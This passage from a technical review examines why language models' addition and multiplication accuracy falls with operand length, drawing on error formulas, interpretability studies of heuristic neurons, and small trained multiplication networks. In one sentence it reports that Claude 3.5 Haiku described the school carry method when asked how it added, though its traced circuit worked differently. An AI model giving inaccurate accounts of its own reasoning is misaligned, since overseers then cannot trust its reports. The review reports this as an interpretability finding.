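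GPT-4o's scores in *Number Cookbook* allow a rough comparison. Fitting the threshold formula to the scores on the two shorter ranges of lengths gives a q of about 2, and the formula then predicts 20% at 15 to 20 digits. The product curve predicted 55%. Hou and colleagues' four curves, fitted to the same two scores, predict between 2% and 10%. The measured score was 15%, so the threshold formula does much better than a constant error rate. But the measured score lies between the predictions of the threshold formula and the four curves, and three rough scores aren't enough to choose among them.

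Testing longer sums would distinguish the competing formulas more clearly. At four times the half-accuracy length, the threshold formula with q = 2 gives an accuracy of about 4%, or eight right answers in 200. The curve that Hou and colleagues prefer gives well under 1% for any of the growth rates they fitted, or at most one right answer in 200. Most researchers stop testing well before that length because nearly every answer is wrong.

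Stray attention could also cause some of the noise in the carry that Wen and colleagues describe. The noise grows when the model adds more numbers, and they attribute part of this growth to attention being spread over more tokens. But the extra length alone wouldn't explain all of it. In their fits, the noise rose fivefold between adding three 10-digit numbers and adding five. The number of digits rose by only two-thirds, so the noise should have risen by two-thirds if the size of the error grew in proportion to length, as it does with α = 1.

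### Tagging digits with powers of x

If models confuse digits because they look alike, labelling each digit with its position should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on multiplication by asking the model to treat numbers as polynomials and, at each stage, write every coefficient on its own line with a label such as P0 or P1. In their example, 34 × 25, 34 becomes 3x + 4 and 25 becomes 2x + 5, and the product is 6x² + 23x + 20. The model then works through the carries from the lowest power. 20 leaves a 0 and carries 2, 23 + 2 leaves a 5 and carries 2, and 6 + 2 gives 8, so the answer is 850.

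With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than both Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro were with the ordinary prompt. Flash's fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and its half-accuracy length rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro.

This is the closest the paper comes to a prediction made in advance. The attention account gave a reason to expect an improvement, but not how large it would be, and the improvement was large. It isn't clear how much of it came from the tags. The ordinary prompt already told the model to multiply 7869 by each digit of the other number (or the reverse, depending on which was shorter) and add the results. The polynomial prompt changed the method, made the model write more intermediate results, and warned it twice to check for missing or repeated digits. A fairer comparison would keep the polynomial steps and the warnings but remove the tags.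 Raju and Netrapalli tried the polynomial prompt only on Flash.

### What sets the noise rate

The formula has a theoretical derivation, but the paper fits every curve to data, with a separate pair of r and q values for each of the 24 combinations of eight tasks and three models. These values depend on the prompt as well as the model. A prompt that prescribed a procedure for addition cut r by more than half for Flash and by three-quarters for DeepSeek. A more demanding test would estimate r and q from short sums and then predict accuracy on longer ones. Hou and colleagues do something similar when they compare their curves partly by how well each predicts accuracy at a length left out of the fit.

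The data also can't confirm that the variance grows as the square of length. When Raju and Netrapalli repeated their fits with different values of α, the average misfit over all tasks and models was 0.49 for both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and lowest, at 0.48, for α = 0.74. They prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret as a number of wrong tokens, but the results for binary addition make that a fairly weak reason.

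The choice of α greatly affects how much improvement to expect from a better model. If r fell by half and q stayed the same, the half-accuracy length would rise by 41% with α = 1 but double with α = 1/2.

The derivation doesn't tie r to the number of parameters. A larger model might have more precise queries and keys, but Raju and Netrapalli don't estimate by how much, and their results show no simple pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger of the two Google models, has a much lower r than Flash on multiplication. Its r is higher on addition by the prescribed procedure, though its very low q there makes the two values of r hard to compare.

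They inferred the attention errors from the answers without inspecting any attention weights. They had little choice with Gemini, but anyone can download DeepSeek R1. One could measure how much attention its heads give to irrelevant digits in sums of 10, 20 and 40 digits, and check whether the resulting errors grow in proportion to length or to its square root. With an estimate of how large an error has to be to change a digit, one could also use those measurements to set r before grading any sums.

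## How many sums the learned heuristics cover

Raju and Netrapalli compared real models with an idealized one that adds perfectly at every length, but a language model may contain nothing like that procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) argues that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each make some answers more likely. If so, a model's accuracy depends on its heuristic coverage, the share of problems for which its rules are enough to pick out the right answer.

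### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic arithmetic operations. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", usually with operands from 0 to 300. Every operand and answer had to fit in one token, which limited answers to about 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for the other two. The study has no direct evidence about larger answers.

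To find the circuit, they copied the activity of one attention head or MLP layer from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, addition needed only six attention heads and the MLPs. Three of those heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token. Probes could read the answer at that token only from layer 16 of 32 onward, so the later MLPs seem to compute it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, had found similar roles for heads and MLPs in two sizes of Llama 2, where fewer than 5% of the heads mattered.

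Within each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one simple rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand leaves 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
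| Equal operands | Both operands are the same, which favours 0 in subtraction |

A neuron that responds to both operands usually raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, while one that responds to a single operand often supplies information to later layers instead.

### Picking one answer out of a thousand

A few rules of this kind can together determine an answer, though no single one can. Take 147 + 255 = 402, and suppose the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. Three rules are enough: the answer is between 390 and 419, it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and it is divisible by 6. Each combination of remainders for 5 and 6 occurs once every 30 numbers, and the range contains exactly 30 numbers, so only 402 fits all three rules.

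| Rules available | Answers that fit |
|---|---|
| Range, division by 5, division by 6 | 1 |
| Range, division by 5 | 6 |
| Range, division by 6 | 5 |
| Division by 5, division by 6 | 33 |

If each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it, 402 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. Without the rule about division by 6, 402 ties with 392, 397, 407, 412 and 417. A model that picks at random among these six numbers is right one time in six.

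A fourth rule, that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, fits 402 but none of the other five numbers. With this rule added, the model can lose any one of the three remainder rules and still find the answer. It still needs the range rule, because 192, 612 and 822 have the same three remainders as 402.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by disabling all the neurons that belonged to one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. So the rules affect the answers, but the model usually still answers correctly without any one of them, as expected from the example with four rules. In a second test, the researchers used the numbers in a problem to work out which rules should apply to it, then disabled neurons for several of those rules at once. This reduced accuracy much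 more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

### Why some sums still go wrong

Llama 3 8B got 97% of the additions right. Could that figure have been derived from the model's rules? Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few rules might apply to a problem, or the neurons might apply their rules unreliably or too weakly.

In a comparison of 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a simple count of rules doesn't predict errors. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was a slightly better predictor, as it was a little higher in the problems the model solved.

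A better measure might be how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest-scoring wrong answer's. In the example, 392 satisfies two of the first three rules, so it also gets much of the support that the neurons give 402. Their total contribution to 402 can therefore be high even when the model chooses 392. Nikankin and colleagues measured only the contribution to the right answer.

Unreliable neurons would matter a lot if the model had only one for each rule. The procedure counts a neuron as following a rule if at least 60% of the problems it promotes most strongly fit that rule. Suppose each neuron responds to 60% of the problems it should, independently of the others. If an answer depends on three rules with one neuron each, all three neurons would respond 0.6³ = 22% of the time. With five neurons per rule, at least one neuron for every rule would respond (1 − 0.4⁵)³ = 97% of the time.

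That equals Llama's accuracy on addition, but only because I picked five to make it match. Predicting the accuracy would require measuring how reliably each neuron responds and how often neurons fail on the same problems, then adding up the scores for every possible answer. This calculation is manageable for sums of two numbers up to 300, since there are only about 90,000 of them.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

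Anthropic's researchers found a tidier combination of rules in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59, an example they first traced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using more interpretable units, called features, and followed how these features affect one another.

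The model works on the sum along two paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 acts as an entry in a lookup table and feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

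The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The model needs no separate carry, because its size estimate already includes it. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1.

If the last digit is right, this method gives the correct answer as long as the estimated size is off by less than 5. A larger error would make the answer wrong by exactly 10, which is also the most common mistake that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, though they suspected a different cause. With three-digit answers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the right value, over a range ten times as large, unless the model also had rules for the last two digits together. This is a reason to expect accuracy to fall as answers get longer within a single token, but we can't predict how fast because nobody has measured how large the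 errors in the estimate are.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in quite different text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model predicts the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model therefore reuses a single entry from its addition table in many contexts, which it could hardly do if it had memorised whole sums.

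Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the second network imitates the model imperfectly. They don't report how often the two paths produce the wrong sum.

### Memorised sums and reusable rules

The effect of length on coverage depends on what a model has stored. Adding one digit to both operands multiplies the number of possible pairs by 100. A model that had memorised a million sums could cover all the pairs of three-digit numbers but very few of the longer ones:

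| Operand length | Pairs of numbers | Share covered by a million memorised sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 100% |
| 3 | 810,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 81 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 0.012% |

A table for pairs of single digits has only 100 entries, and a model that reuses it in every column can cover numbers of any length, though it still has to find the right digits and handle carries.

GPT-3's published addition scores help distinguish these cases. Beyond three digits, the largest model's accuracy fell roughly threefold with each extra digit, far less than the hundredfold drop expected if it had only memorised a fixed set of sums. Memorised sums therefore can't account for most of its correct answers on the longer problems.

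The heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues could belong to either case. A rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" applies to a whole token, and it's not obvious what it would do in the middle of a 50-digit number. Baeumel and colleagues suggest in *Modular Arithmetic* that such rules may be fragments of circuits for separate digits. A neuron that responds to answers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 could be responding to a units digit of 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to answers from 200 to 290 could be responding mostly to the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 most digit-specific neurons for each digit in ten layers of Llama 3 8B and found that many showed patterns like those of the heuristics, though they call this result preliminary.

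Claude 3.5 Haiku may also reuse its lookup features within longer numbers. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of costs, where $26,880 was due to rise by $8,970 and the next figure began with 35. The model was probably adding 26 thousand and about 9 thousand to get the start of that figure. This example shows that the feature was active, but doesn't show that the model needed it.

If a model applied the same rules to every token and each token's rules worked independently, accuracy would again follow the product curve, with the coverage for one token, q, replacing the accuracy on each digit. Using Llama 3 8B's 97% for q gives a predicted accuracy of 60% on 50-digit sums, which take up 17 tokens. Using Yan's 99.7% for three-digit sums, measured on the Instruct version of the model, gives 95% on the same 50-digit sums.

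These two predictions differ widely because of a difference of three percentage points in accuracy on short sums, which were tested with different prompts and ranges of operands. Both predictions rely on a measured accuracy, q, so neither is a forecast, and the formula leaves out carries between tokens. A fairly easy way to test whether the rules are reused would be to find the neurons that matter for three-digit sums and disable them while Llama writes the second or third token of a longer answer.

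### More rules in larger models

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a general theory that could connect the number of rules to the size of a model. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. Networks first learn the quanta that are useful most often, and a larger network has room for more quanta.

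They also assume that the chance of needing the k-th most useful skill, on a random piece of text, follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is positive. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors whenever it needs one of the others. Adding up p_k over all the skills after the n-th gives a total proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, C, then a network with N parameters learns about N/C skills, so

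loss − L∞ ∝ N^−α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became. Although the network learns each skill abruptly, the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of how common it was, while the average loss followed a power law.

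The evidence from language models is weaker. In the first six sizes of the Pythia family, the loss fell with α = 0.083, but the seventh and largest model did not fit this trend. With this α, a model ten times as large would have ten times as many skills but only 17% less avoidable loss. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model according to which parameters they seemed to depend on. In one group, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory implies −1.083. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

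They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one, which would mean that several skills contribute to each prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how model size affects loss but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

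### From skills to operand length

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a future ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. Suppose first that adding numbers of each length is a separate skill. Under the power law, the rank of a skill that helps with frequency p grows as p^(−1/(α+1)). With α = 0.083, a skill that is ten times rarer therefore needs a model about 8.4 times as large. If each extra digit in the operands made sums ten times rarer in the training text, it would also require about 8.4 times as many parameters.

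If each extra digit made sums ten times rarer, the predicted gain from the 13-billion to the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would be about 1.2 digits. The length at which the models got half of the additions right actually rose by about 1.5 digits, from about 2 to about 3.5, which is fairly close. But the tenfold figure is only an illustration, and if each extra digit made sums a hundred times rarer, the predicted gain would be 0.6 digits.

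If a model reuses the same heuristics in every column or token, longer sums don't need new ones. A larger model would then improve at all lengths, by covering more cases or covering them more reliably. Accuracy would rise gradually with model size if the missing heuristics varied widely in usefulness, but abruptly if they were about equally useful, because models would then learn them at similar sizes.

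The order in which Pythia-6.9B learned its heuristics fits either version. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of the model saved every 10,000 training steps, starting at step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic. The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually. At each stage, these neurons provided on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to accuracy, and disabling 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied to a problem always reduced accuracy almost to zero. So the model seems to have added to its collection of rules without replacing an earlier method. Each rule could still have appeared suddenly, since an average over thousands of neurons would hide the separate jumps.

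Applying the theory properly would require listing the rules, finding which sums depend on each, estimating how often each rule helps with ordinary training text, and checking whether models of increasing size learn the more often useful rules first. The Pythia models are well suited to this because their training text is public and they are available in many sizes.

Nobody seems to have derived an accuracy for each model size from the rules its heuristic neurons follow. The closest study is *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which sorts heuristic neurons for addition into families in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It compares how the same neurons behave on symbols, code and word problems, and finds that a neuron's rules mostly agree across these forms at all three sizes.

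Comparing neuron counts between models would also need care. The figure of 3,200 for Llama 3 8B comes from taking 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. Taking 200 per layer in a deeper model would give a higher count even if that model had no more rules. Llama 3 70B appears to use heuristics much like those of the 8B model. Both models got 97% of the additions right, but the 70B model was better at multiplication (99% against 84%) and worse at integer division (73% against 92%).

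### Common numbers and rare ones

Before anyone had identified these neurons, researchers had noticed that models calculate better with common numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J and two smaller models whose training text is public. The first operand was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They counted how often each number occurs in the training text and compared accuracy on the most common tenth and the rarest tenth.

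With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88% of the additions right, and its accuracy was 17 percentage points higher for common first operands than for rare ones. It got only 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 78 points. For example, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The smaller models did well only on the more common numbers.

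Even the less common of these numbers occur millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and common numbers may well be easier for other reasons, such as being round. But if frequency itself matters, the model need not have memorised the sums. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons in the first MLP detect properties of each number, such as being over 100 or ending in 8, and the later rules depend on this information. If a model represents less common numbers less accurately, it would apply all its rules to them less reliably.

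Such a gap can't be as large for newer models on short sums. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98.0% of all sums of two numbers below 100. Even if all its mistakes had been on the rarest tenth of the problems, its accuracy on those problems would still have been 80%.

Number frequency could help predict which sums of a given length a model gets wrong, but it does not directly explain why accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. Almost no random 20-digit number appears in full in the training text, but its three-digit pieces are no rarer than those of a random 6-digit number. If rare pieces caused errors at a constant average rate, accuracy would follow the product curve again. Explaining a faster decline would require counting how often long sums appear in the training text, which is a different count from the one Razeghi and colleagues made.

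GPT-J's scores also show how much any estimate of coverage depends on the prompt. Razeghi and colleagues found that the model got 1.6% of the additions right without a solved example and 88% with two. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the rules it had learned were the same too. Nikankin and colleagues also tested it without examples and measured 23% accuracy on operands up to 300. A score this low may be due as much to the model failing to recognise the task as to gaps in its rules.

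## Multiplication

As numbers get longer, language models lose accuracy much sooner in multiplication than in addition. GPT-3, for example, solved every two-digit sum but fewer than a third of the two-digit products. Since long multiplication consists of many small multiplications and additions, an account of errors in addition should at least suggest how fast accuracy falls in multiplication.

### Digit products and their carries

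To multiply two L-digit numbers on paper, one multiplies every digit of the first by every digit of the second, which makes L² digit products, and adds those that share a place value. The example 147 × 255 = 37,485 has nine of them:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products | 1×2 | 1×5 + 4×2 | 1×5 + 4×5 + 7×2 | 4×5 + 7×5 | 7×5 |
| Column sum | 2 | 13 | 39 | 55 | 35 |
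| Carry from the right | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | none |
| Total | 3 | 17 | 44 | 58 | 35 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

When multiplying two L-digit numbers, the middle column contains L products and the columns at the ends contain one each. Carries also grow with length, reaching up to 9L − 1, which is 26 for three-digit numbers and 89 for ten-digit numbers, whereas a carry in the sum of two numbers is at most 1. Doubling the length of the operands doubles the work of adding them and quadruples the work of multiplying them.

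### One column of lookahead

Suppose that a model multiplies with the one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues describe for addition. It knows the sum of the column it is writing and the sum of the next column to the right, but not the carry that enters that next column. For 147 × 255, this leaves the following possibilities:

| Answer digit | Column sum | Next column | Unknown carry into the next column | Possible digits | Correct digit |
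|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred thousands | 0 | 2 | 0 to 18 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 2 | 13 | 0 to 26 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Thousands | 13 | 39 | 0 to 17 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 39 | 55 | 0 to 8 | 4, 5 | 4 |
| Tens | 55 | 35 | none | 8 | 8 |
| Units | 35 | none | none | 5 | 5 |

For every product of two three-digit numbers, the rule determines the units and tens digits. It determines the hundreds digit only if the tens column sums to a number ending in 0 or 1. It never determines the three leading digits, because the unknown carry can take more than ten values. For addition, the same rule fails to determine a digit only when the next column sums to 9.

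A model that picked at random among the possible digits would get this product right one time in 54, but in *Close enough?*, Qwen3.5-2B got about a quarter of three-digit products right without writing out any steps.

The strict rule therefore can't describe how that model multiplies, at least if the model guesses at random. A model could guess better by choosing the likelier carries, or it could get the leading digits from a rough estimate. Here, 150 × 250 = 37,500 gives the 3 and the 7, but a rough estimate doesn't help with the middle digits.

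### An error rate for each digit product

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tried to explain why models fail at tasks with many steps. They drew long multiplication as a computation graph, in which each digit or intermediate result is a point and arrows lead to it from the numbers used to calculate it. The longest chain of arrows gives the depth of the problem. Dividing the number of points by the depth gives the average parallelism, or how many calculations are in progress at once. The models' accuracy fell towards zero as parallelism rose.

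They also proved two results about how errors build up. The first concerns an answer that combines n separate applications of the same step. If each one independently goes wrong with probability ε, accuracy is at most about (1 − ε)ⁿ, apart from a small chance that wrong results happen to combine into the right answer. The other concerns a chain, in which each step works on the result of the step before. If c is the largest possible chance of getting back to the right value after a mistake, the accuracy s after n steps satisfies

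s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) s_(n−1) + c.

Accuracy then falls towards c/(c + ε) or lower, which is close to zero if recoveries are much rarer than mistakes.

Long multiplication combines both cases. It has L separate rows, and each row is a chain of L one-digit multiplications. If the model never recovers from a mistake and always adds the rows correctly, the accuracy is

A(L) = (1 − ε)^(L²).

The formula for accuracy in multiplying two L-digit numbers is the product curve for addition with L², the number of digit products, in place of L. Dziri and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy at 59% when multiplying two three-digit numbers, which implies an error rate of 5.7% for each digit product. For two four-digit numbers, the formula then gives 0.59^(16/9), or 39%. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, GPT-4 scored 4%.

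The error rate would have to triple to 18% to match that score. Counting the additions as well wouldn't make the formula fit, because their number also grows roughly as L². If the error rate stayed the same, the number of places where an error can occur would have to grow about sixfold between three and four digits, but the number of digit products grows only by a factor of 1.8.

Dziri and colleagues also suspected that models match parts of a problem to calculations they have seen before, an explanation closer to heuristic coverage. To test this, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems that each needed at most nine single-digit products. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen. But it solved only 2% of problems that multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number, which need twelve single-digit products, as Quanta Magazine reports.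 Accumulated errors can't explain that drop, because a model that got 99% right with nine single-digit products should still get 98.7% right with twelve.

Training GPT-3 on fully written-out working didn't help with larger problems either, even when training continued long after its accuracy had levelled off. Tokenization doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because GPT2-XL, an older model, still failed on three-digit products after being trained from scratch on 90 million products with a token for each digit.

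In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written working. These models evidently didn't always depend on the steps they wrote, contrary to the formula's assumption that a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

### Measured accuracy by number of digits

Newer small models show the same steep fall in scores as GPT-4. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave models bare problems and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer, which left no room for written steps. The table compares their results for Google's Gemma 4 E2B with predictions from the formula above, whose error rate is set from the model's score on two-digit products.

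| Operand lengths | Digit products | Most products in one column | Constant error per product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2 | 40% (used to set the rate) | 40% |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 2 | 16% | 11.6% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 3 | 13% | 2.6% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 3 | 6% | 0.8% |

The formula's predictions are somewhat too high for the second and third rows and far off after that. A 3 × 3 multiplication has only one more digit product than a 2 × 4 one, but Gemma's accuracy on it was less than a quarter as high. The obvious difference is that the middle column of a 3 × 3 multiplication has three digit products to add instead of two.

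Qwen3.5-2B seems to have the same difficulty. It got 26.5% of the 3 × 3 products right. If it did no better on 3 × 4 than on 3 × 3, the published totals imply that it got at least 63% of the 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 products combined right.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) proposes a different measure of difficulty, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, and reports that it strongly predicts accuracy. For two L-digit numbers without zeros, the measure equals 4L², so it grows at the same rate as the number of digit products. It also can't distinguish some multiplications with different digit lengths. For example, if there are no zeros, multiplying a 2-digit number by a 4-digit number scores 36, and so does multiplying two 3-digit numbers.

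Qwen's mistakes point more directly to the middle column. For products of up to 2 × 2 digits, the counts in *Close enough?* imply that about 97% of the wrong answers had a wrong tens digit. In a 2 × 2 product, only the tens column adds two products of digits. For 3 × 3, the middle column is the hundreds, and about 76% of the wrong answers had a wrong digit there.

Most of these errors are probably not missed carries. A carry that is off by one changes whether the digit is even or odd, but 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% for random mistakes. The model apparently computes a digit's remainder after division by 2 more accurately than its remainder after division by 5, and both are needed to determine the digit. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama that follow narrow rules of this kind. In the two highest columns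 of the longest products, however, 64% and 85% of Qwen's wrong digits were off by one, which fits faulty carries.

The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the Llama and Gemma models didn't show it. The smaller Qwen model was more accurate overall than the 2-billion-parameter one (60.8% against 56.4%), so a larger model isn't always better at multiplying, even within the same family.

Much larger models can multiply longer numbers without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, given ten solved examples, got 90.6% of four-digit products right. GPT-4 had scored 4% three years earlier.

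When models write out their reasoning, their accuracy falls steeply only at longer numbers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o already struggled at four.

More recent results are better but patchy. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, reported in a June 2026 update that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of its multiplications right. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest, a nine-digit problem. The comparison is unreliable because the earlier test rounded the expected answer to that problem and may have marked correct replies wrong.

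*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% on multiplication with operands of up to eight digits, that smaller models collapsed at four, and that all of them failed at 15. For once, the L² formula isn't far off. A model that scored exactly 50% at eight digits should score about 9% at 15. A model that started well above 50% should do much better than that, so the exact scores matter. (For multiplication by a fixed number, where the number of digit products grows only in proportion to L, Raju and Netrapalli's fitted curves reach 50% at about 8 to 12 digits.)

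### The first digit and the last

A single accuracy for the whole answer doesn't show how much accuracy varies from digit to digit. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo measured the probability three models gave to the correct first and last digits of a product when they answered without writing out steps. They ran each model many times with random parts switched off and averaged the results over ten problems of each size.

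| Model | Digit | 2 × 2 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | First | 97% | 99% |
| | Last | 74% | 22% |
| | Last, given the correct earlier digits | 85% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | First | 84% | 86% |
| | Last | 78% | 13% |
| | Last, given the correct earlier digits | 82% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | First | 81% | 87% |
| | Last | 52% | 11% |
| | Last, given the correct earlier digits | 64% | 25% |

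On paper, unlike for the models, the first digit is harder to find than the last, because it can depend on every digit of both numbers, while the last digit depends only on their last digits. Gambardella and colleagues think the models find the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the right first digit. Dziri and colleagues had already calculated that the leading digits of two numbers give a lot of information about the leading digits of their product, and predicted that models would learn this shortcut.

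The last digit is more informative about how accuracy depends on length. At every length, calculating it takes only the product of the two numbers' last digits, with no carry to add. Yet the models' confidence in it fell steeply from two digits to five, even when they received all the correct earlier digits. The number of digit products and the size of the carries can't explain this drop. The models may have had more trouble finding the right digits in longer numbers, as Raju and Netrapalli's attention account would suggest, or they may have lost track of how long the answer should be. In the 592 × 392 example, both Llama models' most common choice at the last place was to end the answer without writing a digit.

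A model can't get the whole answer right more often than it gets the last digit right. In this test, that would limit Mistral to about 22% accuracy on five-digit products, even if it computed the middle columns perfectly.

### Small networks that learn to multiply

Researchers can see where the middle digits go wrong by training a small network only on multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, writing every number with the units digit first. With ordinary training on problems and answers, the network got about 1% of products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

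They then trained the same two-layer design in another way. At first, the training examples included the written working, and at each stage the researchers removed a little more of it until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got 100% right without writing any steps. It calculates each digit as follows:

1. In the first layer, each head reads one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position, well before the network needs it.
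2. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer return to the positions that hold the products for that column and the ones before it.
3. The network combines these products into a running sum, which is the column sum plus the incoming carry. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry.

The network trained in the ordinary way never learns to collect the products for the middle columns. It quickly learns the units, the tens and the leading digit, then the hundreds, and makes no further progress on the other four digits. On average it gets 81% of the digits right. If errors were independent and equally common in all eight digits, 19% of its answers would be entirely right. Only about 1% are, because nearly every answer has a mistake in the middle digits.

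To check this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training but also trained the second-layer heads to predict the running sum. Accuracy rose to 99%, so the two-layer network was large enough, and ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

On longer numbers, the same network with ordinary training should learn a few digits at each end of the product and fail on everything between, so exact-match accuracy would stay near zero from four digits on. The successful design should run out of storage beyond about 12 digits, because multiplying two L-digit numbers requires L² digit products, and four first-layer heads at roughly 3L positions can store only about 12L. The limit wouldn't be strict, since one head in the network with the extra reward seems to read all the digits it needs at once. Bai and colleagues studied only four-digit numbers, so neither prediction has been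 tested.

The claim that size doesn't help is also open to doubt. The paper cites a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on multiplication after fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-397B now gets most four-digit products right. Increasing size tenfold or a hundredfold may improve accuracy even though going from 2 layers to 12 did not, or the larger models may have had better training data.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the distances are long only because transformers read numbers as a single line of digits. Arranging the digit products in a two-dimensional grid means that each step needs only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters is then enough. This may well be right about multiplication, but language models do read numbers as a single line of digits.

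Putting spaces between digits, a much smaller change to the layout, also improves accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained six-layer networks on a million products of four-digit numbers, with the answer written from the left. Without spaces, the network got 1% right. With spaces, three networks with different random starting values got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The researchers suggest that the spaces give the network somewhere to prepare each digit. Without them, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next.

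In the most accurate network, the activity at the space before a digit lies on a ring, and the angle gives the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. The researchers copied this activity between problems with different carries and the same or nearly the same column sum. For the thousands digit, copying it after the fifth of the six layers gave the answer implied by the source problem's carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums match, the copied activity could hold the carry plus the column sum instead of the carry alone. For some other columns, the carry first appears at the space before the neighbouring digit and then moves to the space before its own digit.

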